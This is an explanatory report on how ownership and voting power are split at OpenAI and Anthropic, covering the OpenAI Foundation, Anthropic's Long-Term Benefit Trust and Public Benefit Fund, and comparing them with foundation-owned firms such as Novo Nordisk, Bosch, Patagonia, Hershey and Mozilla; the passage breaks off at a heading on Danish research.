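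A transfer of shares to the government could cost the OpenAI Foundation far more than an ordinary investment round. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all shareholders would share the cost, and the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation, it alone would lose the full $42.6 billion. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't clarified where the shares would come from.

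### What a public offering would change

Altman has ruled out a public offering in 2026, though OpenAI may list its shares in 2027. A listing would give the Foundation's stake a market price every trading day and, once any lock-up ended, make the stake easier to sell.

A public listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Many companies simplify their share classes before going public, but OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval for any change that disproportionately harmed the Class N stock. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive. The Foundation can insist on this, but most of the people who would make that decision would also be planning the offering.

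US stock exchanges exempt a company from having a majority of independent directors if a single holder has more than half the votes in board elections. OpenAI would probably qualify because of the Class N stock, but it couldn't make full use of the exemption, since it has separately agreed to keep an independent majority.

If OpenAI went public, shareholders could also sue more easily. In a private public benefit corporation, they need at least 2% of the shares to bring a claim that the directors have failed to balance the company's interests properly. At a value of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. Once a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with $2 million of stock bring the same claim. Some might use it to defend the mission, but others might argue that the directors had given profits too little weight.

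The public would probably learn more from the offering than it has from the Foundation. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe who controls it and file its important contracts. Those contracts might include the agreement that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right.

### What the Foundation does with its money

At the closing, Taylor announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means reducing the risks of AI and helping society cope with them. The announcement gave no deadline. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the money.

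Most of the OpenAI Foundation's early grants were small. In 2025 it awarded $41 million to more than 200 organisations, an average of about $200,000 each. In March 2026 the Foundation announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Its plans included research on Alzheimer's disease, open health data, protection against biological threats and independent testing of AI models.

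The Foundation also named its first senior staff. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, leads its work on disease. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its work on AI resilience. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice-president, runs a programme that helps charities use AI, and Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI, became director of operations. Robert Kaiden, who had worked at Deloitte and Twitter, is chief financial officer.

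Three of these five people had worked for OpenAI, which the Foundation oversees. They know its technology well, which is useful for making grants about AI. But someone with friends at OpenAI, and possibly shares in the company, may find it harder to fund research that embarrasses it.

Critics complained in September that the Foundation was moving slowly. It had no chief executive, and $1 billion was only about 0.5% of its wealth. It has since sped up, and by early December it had approved the full $1 billion. Its newer projects include weather and crop forecasting for small farmers and AI that people can use by voice, which it announced in September.

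#### Wealth on paper

Many people are sceptical of the $167 billion figure because almost all of it is shares in one private company. Nobody has offered to buy the whole stake. The Foundation's holdings were worth 25 times the $6.6 billion of shares that OpenAI's employees sold in October 2025. If the Foundation tried to sell a large part of its stake at once, the price would probably fall.

This objection matters little for the Foundation's present budget, because the Foundation could raise $1 billion by selling about half a percent of its stake. The objection is more serious if people treat the $167 billion as money the charity will certainly be able to spend. If OpenAI's value fell by 50%, the Foundation's stake would lose more than three times the entire $25 billion commitment, and the warrant might lose more than half its value.

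#### Who should pay

In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing directly from their businesses. Not For Private Gain worried that the Foundation was paying for something OpenAI's business could and would have funded itself.

If OpenAI Group gives away $10 million, the Foundation bears about $2.2 million of the cost as a shareholder, and the other shareholders bear the rest. If the Foundation makes the grant instead, it bears the whole cost and saves the other shareholders about $7.8 million. The grant can still be a good one, since helping workers fits the mission, but the directors who choose which organisation pays also have duties to the shareholders who benefit.

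### Is the control real?

During the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety".

Critics took this as a sign that the Foundation's chair did not see it as the company's overseer. That may be unfair to Taylor, because the question was about research, and it makes sense for the scientists to work where the computers are. But an overseer can have its own staff without doing research, just as a bank regulator employs people who can examine a loan book even though it doesn't lend money. The Foundation had hired people to give money away but, as far as outsiders could tell, nobody to examine OpenAI.

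Taylor defends OpenAI more broadly by saying that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The foundation's legal powers give this claim considerable support. Few charities can dismiss the whole board of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and few companies must ignore shareholders' interests when deciding whether a product is safe. Altman said in October 2026 that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price.

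There is much less evidence about how the Foundation uses these powers. It has appointed directors, and its safety committee has delayed some models. It is not publicly known to have removed a director of OpenAI Group or refused to approve any of the six kinds of decision that require its consent. This might mean that the company has behaved well, that it consults the Foundation before making proposals, or that the two boards rarely disagree because they have mostly the same members.

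A public refusal that cost investors a lot of money would be strong evidence that the Foundation's control is real. Even without one, the Foundation could make its oversight more credible by moving more of its directors off the company's board, hiring safety staff who report to Kolter's committee, and publishing the reasons for its decisions. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

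## How Anthropic separates voting power from wealth

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it has no claim on the company's profits. The seven co-founders control the vote for the other three seats. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't vote for any director. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to public purposes, but it put them in a fund that the company owns.

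Anthropic wanted the people who choose most of its board to have no financial reason to put profit ahead of safety. At OpenAI, by contrast, one charity appoints every director and also holds a large financial stake. Whether Anthropic's arrangement works depends on who can overrule the people who choose most of its board.

### How the Trust works

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's description of it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as Anthropic. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

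The Trust owns Anthropic's only Class T share. The trustees use it to elect the Class T directors and can generally remove them too. Like other board members, those directors vote on matters such as who should be chief executive. The trustees don't run the company, so if they dislike one of its decisions, they have to persuade their directors or replace them.

The Class T share carries no cash rights, and Anthropic describes the trustees in its S-1 as "financially disinterested".

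At first, the Trust could elect only a minority of the board, and Anthropic planned for it to elect a majority by 2027. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Filling one of those four seats requires additional approval, so the Trust may be able to fill only three on its own.

The Trust has not always filled all its board seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive, left the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The Trust's other three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Shareholders had elected the remaining three directors, Dario Amodei,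 Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

That made three directors on each side. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, although the Trust had the right to a majority.

### Who the trustees are

The Trust has room for five trustees. One place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. The other four trustees appear in Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

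- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, leads a think tank called the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security.

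Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. Short terms let the Trust replace a poor trustee quickly, but also make it easy for a majority to drop a colleague who disagrees with them.

The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint anyone. The Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule that independent directors handle nominations. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Advance notice gives management a chance to object to a trustee who would help oversee it, but not to veto the appointment.

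In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees are best known for work in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Anthropic presented Bernanke's appointment as a way to understand AI's effects on workers and economies. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

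The lack of a specialist matters less if the trustees only have to choose good directors, because they don't have to test AI models and can ask for advice. But they still have to judge whether a director understands AI's dangers well enough to challenge Anthropic's executives, which is hard for people who are new to the subject.

### Could shareholders overrule the Trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority (well above half, such as two thirds or three quarters) agreed. The threshold would rise as the Trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not give the figures.

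This alarmed some people who had hoped the Trust would put safety ahead of profit. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Critics pointed to Amazon and Google, which might have needed few allies to reach the threshold.

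Anthropic reasonably answered that nobody had tried this arrangement at an AI company before, and that trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes that nobody could correct. A high threshold allows a correction when nearly everyone agrees it is needed. It offers much less protection if a few investors hold most of the votes, so the strength of Anthropic's answer depends on figures it had not published.

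The September 2026 certificate of incorporation protects the Trust more than the critics feared. Anthropic can convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agree. loops found nothing in the certificate that would let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, the private document that governs the trustees.

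The agreement's secrecy was itself a problem. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust operated under undisclosed terms and could block major decisions. The certificate shows only part of this power. It requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model, so the trustees would have time to act through their directors.

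There was also a voting agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The certificate implies that the Trust is a party to the agreement. Such an agreement can oblige a shareholder to vote for particular people, so outsiders could not tell how free the trustees were without seeing it.

According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the company can go to court to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. The holding period should stop a hostile investor from buying shares and suing soon afterward. These terms give no similar right to members of the public, although the Trust exists partly for their benefit.

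### What the public offering changed

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, Business Standard reported in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The founders got this power through the single Class F share, owned by their jointly owned company, the Founder LLC. In its filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

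Supervoting shares usually carry cash rights as well as votes. Class F carries only votes, and new shares don't dilute it:

Class F votes = *A* × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

*A* is the number of Class A shares, which carry one vote each. There were about 7.73 billion Class A shares after the offering, so the Class F share had about 7.76 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain just over a billion votes.

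The Class F share determines who fills three board seats and has no effect on the Trust's four. Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two of those three directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. Now the general vote elects all three, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

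The table shows how the main decisions are made. Under Delaware law, a company's board and shareholders must normally both approve a merger or a change to its certificate of incorporation.

| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Electing the four Class T directors | The Trust, with a further approval for one seat |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders, through the Class F share |
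| Appointing or dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Merging the company or changing its certificate | The board and the founders, each of whom can block it |

#### Investors without votes

The offering largely removed the concern that Amazon and Google would override the Trust, because both hold Class N stock, which has votes only where the law requires them. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the offering and a private share sale, before the underwriters bought extra shares. Google and six other companies bought $26 billion of stock in the private sale, all of it Class N.

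These companies have another kind of influence. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Anthropic needs billions of dollars of computing power, so it may listen to its suppliers even if they have no votes.

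Outside shareholders would also struggle to reach a supermajority of the general vote, because the founders have about 61% of it if all their personal shares are Class A.

#### Founders and employees

The founders now seem able to overrule the Trust if employees support them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. Employees other than the founders vote through Class E stock, which has no cash rights and carries votes only on certain matters. Business Standard described this stock as a tie-breaker.

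Founders and employees may be better guardians of the mission than Amazon or Google. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they know its technology well. Requiring the support of both groups also stops the founders from overruling the Trust on their own. But each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and many employees own stock too. The trustees were supposed to be useful because they had no such financial interest.

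OpenAI's history gives another reason for doubt. In November 2023, an employee revolt helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), although the employees had no formal vote. At Anthropic, a similar revolt could have legal force if it concerned a matter on which Class E votes count.

### If the Trust and the founders disagreed

Stokel-Walker asks who at Anthropic could say no when its commercial interests conflict with its mission. For example, if Anthropic built a model that would bring in billions of dollars, the four Class T directors might want to delay it for six months because of a safety problem, while the other three directors might want to release it.

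If every seat is full, the Class T directors win four to three. The founders can't use the Class F share to remove those directors, because only the Trust elects them. The founders could lobby the trustees to choose different directors, or try to overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Either would take time, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime.

If one Class T seat is vacant, the vote is three to three, and the September certificate would have let Dario Amodei break the tie. A vacancy can therefore determine whether the Trust's directors can stop a release.

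The Class T directors might also side with management. The Trust chose Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell, but they don't have to vote as the trustees would like. Experienced executives may in good faith favour growth when they weigh Anthropic's mission against its shareholders' returns. No public dispute between the Trust and Anthropic's founders has yet tested any of this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put more pressure on the structure.

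#### When the founders leave

If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. If 70% of the public's votes favoured a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would too, so the public shareholders would in effect decide.

Class F disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three remained and a simple majority of them still decided, two founders, such as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

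Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Only about a third of the board will be up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to replace most of it. The Trust's Class T share does not expire, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is weaker because people chosen by a profit-minded owner would interpret those provisions.

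### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The Trust has no money to give away. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a separate Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of its shares to it, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

Stockholders appear to have approved the plan quickly. Their approval was still pending in the early hours of October 26, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Anthropic filed its S-1 later that day, and Lichtenberg, citing the filing, reported that the company had put 846.8 million Class N shares into the Fund.

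#### What 5% is worth

At the offering price of $83, the Fund's shares were worth:

846.8 million × $83 = $70.3 billion

If those shares were exactly 5% of the company, Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares in all. Anthropic (2026) said at the offering's closing that it covered about 1.1 billion Class A shares, almost all of them new. If the 16.9 billion did not include the new shares, the offering reduced the Fund's stake to about 4.7%. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, which made the Fund's holding worth $75.3 billion.

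The board doesn't have to make any increases, but they could make the Fund much larger. If Anthropic's value rose from a baseline of $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the Fund's portion from 5% to 7%. The Fund's holding would then be worth $157.5 billion, including $45 billion from the extra 2%. Other shareholders would bear this cost after their own shares had gained a great deal, which may make the increases easier for them to accept.

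#### A fund inside the company

The Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Shares placed in it are set aside for charity, but they still belong to Anthropic through its ownership of the Fund.

Suppose a company has 950 shares held by outside owners and issues 50 more to its own subsidiary. The subsidiary holds 5% on paper, but the outside owners still own the whole company, including the subsidiary. If the subsidiary then gives its 50 shares to an independent charity, the charity owns 5% and the outside owners are left with 95%, so they pay for the gift only when the shares are transferred to the charity.

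Anthropic says it chose this form over a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could give in different ways, such as making large donations to established nonprofits or paying particular groups of people directly. It gave the example of workers who lose out because of AI, a problem it had already committed $200 million to study and address. At the offering price, the Fund's shares were worth $70.3 billion, about 350 times that commitment. Divided among a million workers, the shares' value would come to about $70,000 each.

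This flexibility lets the Fund pay every worker in an industry regardless of need. A charity would have trouble doing that, though it can help people who are poor or in distress. The Fund is also exempt from the rules for private foundations, including the 5% annual payout and the ban on self-dealing, so Anthropic can wait as long as it likes before giving anything away.

Anthropic itself has ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It will also keep paying for work that helps both the public and the business, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, from its ordinary budget. This should keep the Fund from paying for things Anthropic would have done anyway, as critics fear the OpenAI Foundation has done.

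#### Who will decide

The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that the Fund would support nonprofits, communities and research on AI's economic effects. In late October, EconoTimes described the recipients and the Fund's governance as undecided, and Anthropic had set no deadline for distributing the money to recipients.

Anthropic's board will control the Fund's spending unless the company gives the Fund independent managers. The Trust elects most of that board, so the trustees could influence the spending indirectly by choosing directors who care about giving the money away. But those directors also have duties to shareholders, who lose a little whenever the Fund makes a grant. This conflict would be strongest when Anthropic was short of cash and a subsidiary held $70 billion of shares.

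An independent board for the Fund and a minimum yearly payout would each reduce the conflict. Patagonia's owners faced a similar choice in 2022, when they gave the votes in their clothing company to a trust and the wealth to a separate nonprofit, which the company doesn't own.

### Does any charity control Anthropic?

No independent charity owns a controlling interest in Anthropic. The table shows where the votes and the wealth are.

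| Holder | Claim on Anthropic's wealth | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | Elects four directors |
| Founder LLC (Class F) | None | Has 50.1% of the vote for the other three |
| Founders, employees and public investors (Class A) | Yes | Share the remaining 49.9% |
| Amazon and Google (Class N) | About 28% | None |
| Public Benefit Fund (Class N) | About 5%, which still belongs to Anthropic | None |

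The Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to a controlling charity, but it has no charitable budget and makes no grants, so it benefits the public only by improving the company's decisions.

Charities could own a substantial share of Anthropic without gaining much power over it. If the founders gave 80% of their shares to charities and every charity kept its votes, those charities would have about 9% of the general vote. Some charitable shareholders have already given their votes to Dario Amodei through irrevocable proxies, so the figure could be lower.

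The Fund's shares would make little difference either. If Anthropic gave all 846.8 million of them to an independent charity and they became voting Class A shares, the charity would have about 5% of the general vote. It could use that vote in elections for three seats, but the founders can already fill those seats by themselves.

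## Companies that foundations owned before AI

Charities controlled large companies long before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, which a foundation has owned since 1882. On average, foundation-owned companies have earned about as much as other companies, although economic theory predicts that they will do badly because nobody in charge gets richer by running them well and no outsider can vote the directors out.

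The table shows how five well-known companies divide cash rights and votes. A company is foundation-owned if a foundation holds a controlling share of its votes. Bosch doesn't quite fit that definition, because a separate body casts the votes, but researchers usually include it.

| Company | Who has the cash rights | Who has the votes | How the shares got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation has about 28%, and other investors have the rest | The foundation, with about 77% | Two insulin makers had foundations, which merged |
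| Bosch | A charity, with about 94% | A partnership of business leaders, with about 93% | The founder's family transferred them from 1964 |
| Patagonia | A 501(c)(4) organisation, with 98% | A purpose trust, with all of them | The founder's family gave them away in 2022 |
| Hershey (in 2002) | A school's trust had 31% | The same trust, with 77% | The founder gave them to the trust |
| Mozilla | A foundation, with all of them | The same foundation, with all of them | The foundation created the company in 2005 |

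### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is the closest precedent for OpenAI's current structure. Its foundation has a modest share of the wealth but firmly controls the board. According to BioSpace, the foundation owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which manages its investments and holds the controlling stake in Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings owns A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares.

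The brothers who started the insulin maker Novo in the 1920s set up a foundation in 1951 to own it, so the foundation did not buy its stake. That foundation merged with the one behind a rival, Nordisk, when the two companies combined in 1989.

In 2025 the foundation used its votes in a disagreement with Novo Nordisk's directors about who should oversee the company's recovery. Wegovy's sales had disappointed, and the company had replaced its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, then joined the company's board as an observer. The company's chair, Helge Lund, said in a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that his board had wanted to add a few new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration".

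Lund gave up his seat, as did the vice chair and five independent directors, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Only the chief executive of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees stayed. On November 14 the shareholders elected Sørensen as chair. The foundation had 77% of the votes, according to Particle News' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, so it would have won even if every other shareholder had opposed it. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained, and California's teachers' pension fund voted against the new directors.

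This episode is good evidence that a foundation can really control a very large company. But the foundation stepped in because the business was struggling, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would give up profit for a charitable purpose.

The intervention also made the foundation less independent of the company. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, and Deccan Herald listed him as a non-independent candidate. He now chaired both the foundation and the company it oversees, although he handed over the chair of Novo Holdings. If the company did badly under him, the foundation's directors would have to judge their own chair. Sørensen told investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" in future, and he planned to stay for two or three years.

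In January 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics of OpenAI were citing the Novo Nordisk Foundation as a better model, partly because its board was fully independent. The board had stopped being fully independent two months earlier.

### Bosch

Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German charity, holds about 94% of the capital of Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools. The charity has no influence over the company's strategy. According to Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026), a partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand has about 93% of the votes but only 0.01% of the capital. The founder's descendants have the other 7% of the votes.

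Robert Bosch, who died in 1942, wanted his successors to secure the company's future and continue his charitable work. His family still owned the whole company in 1964 and moved almost all of its shares to nonprofits over the next 56 years, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) recounts. In the last step, the family gave up about 7.4% of the capital and kept a 0.001% stake that still carries its 7% of the votes.

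The charity transferred its votes to the partnership. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* presents this as a way to separate business from philanthropy, so that the charity can work for the common good without judging the company's commercial decisions. For example, its staff can fund health research without having to defend the company's job cuts.

Restructuring costs, US tariffs and taxes pushed Bosch to a net loss of €363 million in 2025, after a profit of €1.3 billion the year before, according to *Germany's supplier giant Bosch goes in the red* (newmobility.news, 2026). Bosch said it needed to cut about 13,000 more jobs. Its chief executive, Stefan Hartung, said that "even a foundation-owned company" could not ignore business realities, according to Bosch.

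The company nevertheless spent €7.9 billion on research and development that year, more than four times its operating profit of €1.8 billion. Bosch says its ownership structure lets it plan for the long term and pay for large investments early. The charity, by comparison, spent €195 million. If a US private foundation owned the same stake and had to pay out 5% of its value each year, the bill would be roughly:

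94% × €48.4 billion × 5% = €2.3 billion

The €48.4 billion is Bosch's equity in its accounts, and the market value of an unlisted company could be quite different. Even so, the estimated payout is larger than Bosch's operating profit for 2025 and nearly 12 times what the charity spent. Bosch can reinvest so much partly because its charity can wait for the returns.

The people who cast the votes are also charged with protecting the company's long-term existence and financial independence, so they have little reason to seek larger dividends, which would help with neither. The managing partner of the voting partnership also chairs Bosch's supervisory board, so the charity is much more separate from the company than the voters are from the board.

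The partnership seems to take outside conflicts of interest seriously. One of its members, Gerd Chrzanowski, ran the Schwarz Group, whose business increasingly overlapped with Bosch's. According to Bosch, he left the partnership in March 2026 as a precaution.

### Patagonia

Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he founded, in September 2022. In *Earth is now our only shareholder* (Chouinard, 2022), he wrote that he had considered selling Patagonia and donating the money, but a new owner might have abandoned its values or dismissed its staff. He also rejected a public offering because he thought even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for short-term gains.

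The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the company. The trust decides who sits on the board and must approve any change to the company's legal charter. The other 98%, all non-voting shares, went to the Holdfast Collective, a 501(c)(4) organisation that works to protect nature.

Patagonia's founding family gave up far more wealth than power. It elects and oversees the trust's leaders, guides Holdfast's giving and has seats on the company's board. While the family stays involved, Patagonia is still in many ways a family business, but its profits go to environmental causes. The trust will face a harder time once it is led by people who never knew the founder.

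Each year Holdfast receives whatever profit Patagonia does not reinvest. The company expected this to be roughly $100 million a year (*Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is "going purpose"*, 2022), but warned that the amount would depend on the health of the business. FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report* reported that the company had transferred $180 million in total by November 2025, which is about $60 million a year. Holdfast owns 98% of Patagonia but has no vote on how much profit the company keeps.

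Patagonia's ownership structure has not yet faced a crisis. Fortune (2025) described the company as trying to stay true to its purpose through trade wars and other economic pressure. SGB Media put its sales at $1.47 billion in its 2025 financial year. Nobody knows whether the trust would accept years of losses to protect the company's values.

### Hershey

The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company in 2002, and the state of Pennsylvania went to court to stop the sale. Milton Hershey and his wife had set up the trust in 1909 to support a school for poor children, and he later gave the trust most of his shares in the company. The school is not a private foundation, so the trust was exempt from the ownership limit that Congress introduced in 1969.

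By 2002 the trust held 77% of the votes and 31% of the common stock, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Hershey Trust Decides to Kiss Off All Bids*. Just Food reported that more than half of the trust's endowment was in Hershey shares, so if the share price had halved, the school would have lost over a quarter of its wealth. In July the trust announced it was looking for a buyer for Hershey. It said it had a duty to "diversify and protect the assets" (Education Week, 2002).

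Former pupils and Hershey residents protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, argued that a sale could destroy jobs and the local tax base, as Levy reported in *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*. In September, Judge Warren Morgan temporarily blocked the sale so that the court could consider its effects on the area. The trust appealed. Its lawyers said the order kept the trustees from doing their duty, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*.

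The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion for all of Hershey, which would have brought the trust about $3.9 billion. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered about $10.2 billion. The trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject both offers. Their spokesman said that Wrigley wanted to pay partly in its own shares, which would have left the trust poorly diversified, and that the joint offer was too low. He said the court case was only "in the back of people's minds", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*.

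The case probably mattered, because the trustees could not have completed a sale while the judge's order stood. The trust later promised Fisher not to sell control without the court's approval.

#### What the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale of Hershey cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They used an event study, which measures how a share price moves when important news arrives, adjusted for movements in the wider market. They concluded that the trust's control had kept Hershey's value below its potential and that society as a whole was worse off.

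Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was one event at one company. They point out that Hershey's shares easily beat both its industry and the wider market over the four years around it. But the result depends on the period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2008) reported that Hershey's investors earned almost nothing in the five years to June 2008, while Nestlé's earned 19% a year and Cadbury's 10%.

Good returns over a long period would not refute Klick and Sitkoff, because a successful company might have been worth even more to a buyer. Their claim about society is weaker, because a buyer may pay more if it plans to close factories, and the share price does not include the workers' losses.

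The trust never solved its original problem of depending too heavily on one company. In 2016 it still owned nearly a third of Hershey, and the stake made up more than two thirds of its investments, according to Fortune (2016). Sitkoff said this exposed money for needy children to "needless risk". The OpenAI Foundation depends even more heavily on one company, and if it ever wanted to sell control, it too might face opposition from officials and the public.

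### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox web browser. Netscape, an early browser company, started the Mozilla project in 1998, and the foundation took it over in 2003 as an independent charity. The foundation created the corporation in 2005 to handle work that earned money, so no founder donated the shares. OpenAI also began as a charity and later created a company, but Mozilla has never brought outside shareholders into its corporation.

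The Mozilla Foundation has full formal control of the Mozilla Corporation, since it holds every vote and has no investors to satisfy. But most of the corporation's money comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox and also makes the rival browser Chrome. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, told a US court that Firefox brought in about 90% of the corporation's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google therefore provided roughly three quarters of all revenue.

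A judge had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and Muhlheim was testifying because the US government wanted the court to ban such payments. He warned that a ban could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla, whose purpose is to keep the internet open, was therefore defending payments from a monopolist. In September 2025 the judge allowed Google to keep paying.

Mozilla has tried to depend less on Google. It made Yahoo the default search engine in the United States in 2014 but ended that deal and returned to Google three years later. In 2020 the corporation cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. The foundation relies on payments from the corporation, so weak browser revenue affects it too.

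The Mozilla Foundation's ownership prevented anyone from buying Firefox and shutting it down or turning it into an advertising business. But a foundation that fully controls a company can still have very few choices if one customer provides most of the revenue.

### What the Danish research found

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to measure how they usually perform, which five famous cases are too few to show. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied them with colleagues since the 1990s. Most became foundation-owned when a founder, late in life, irrevocably gave the company to a foundation. The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors. In one sample, these directors earned an average of about $13,000 a year, roughly a third of what directors of listed companies received, and got no shares or bonuses.

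#### Survival, debt and executives

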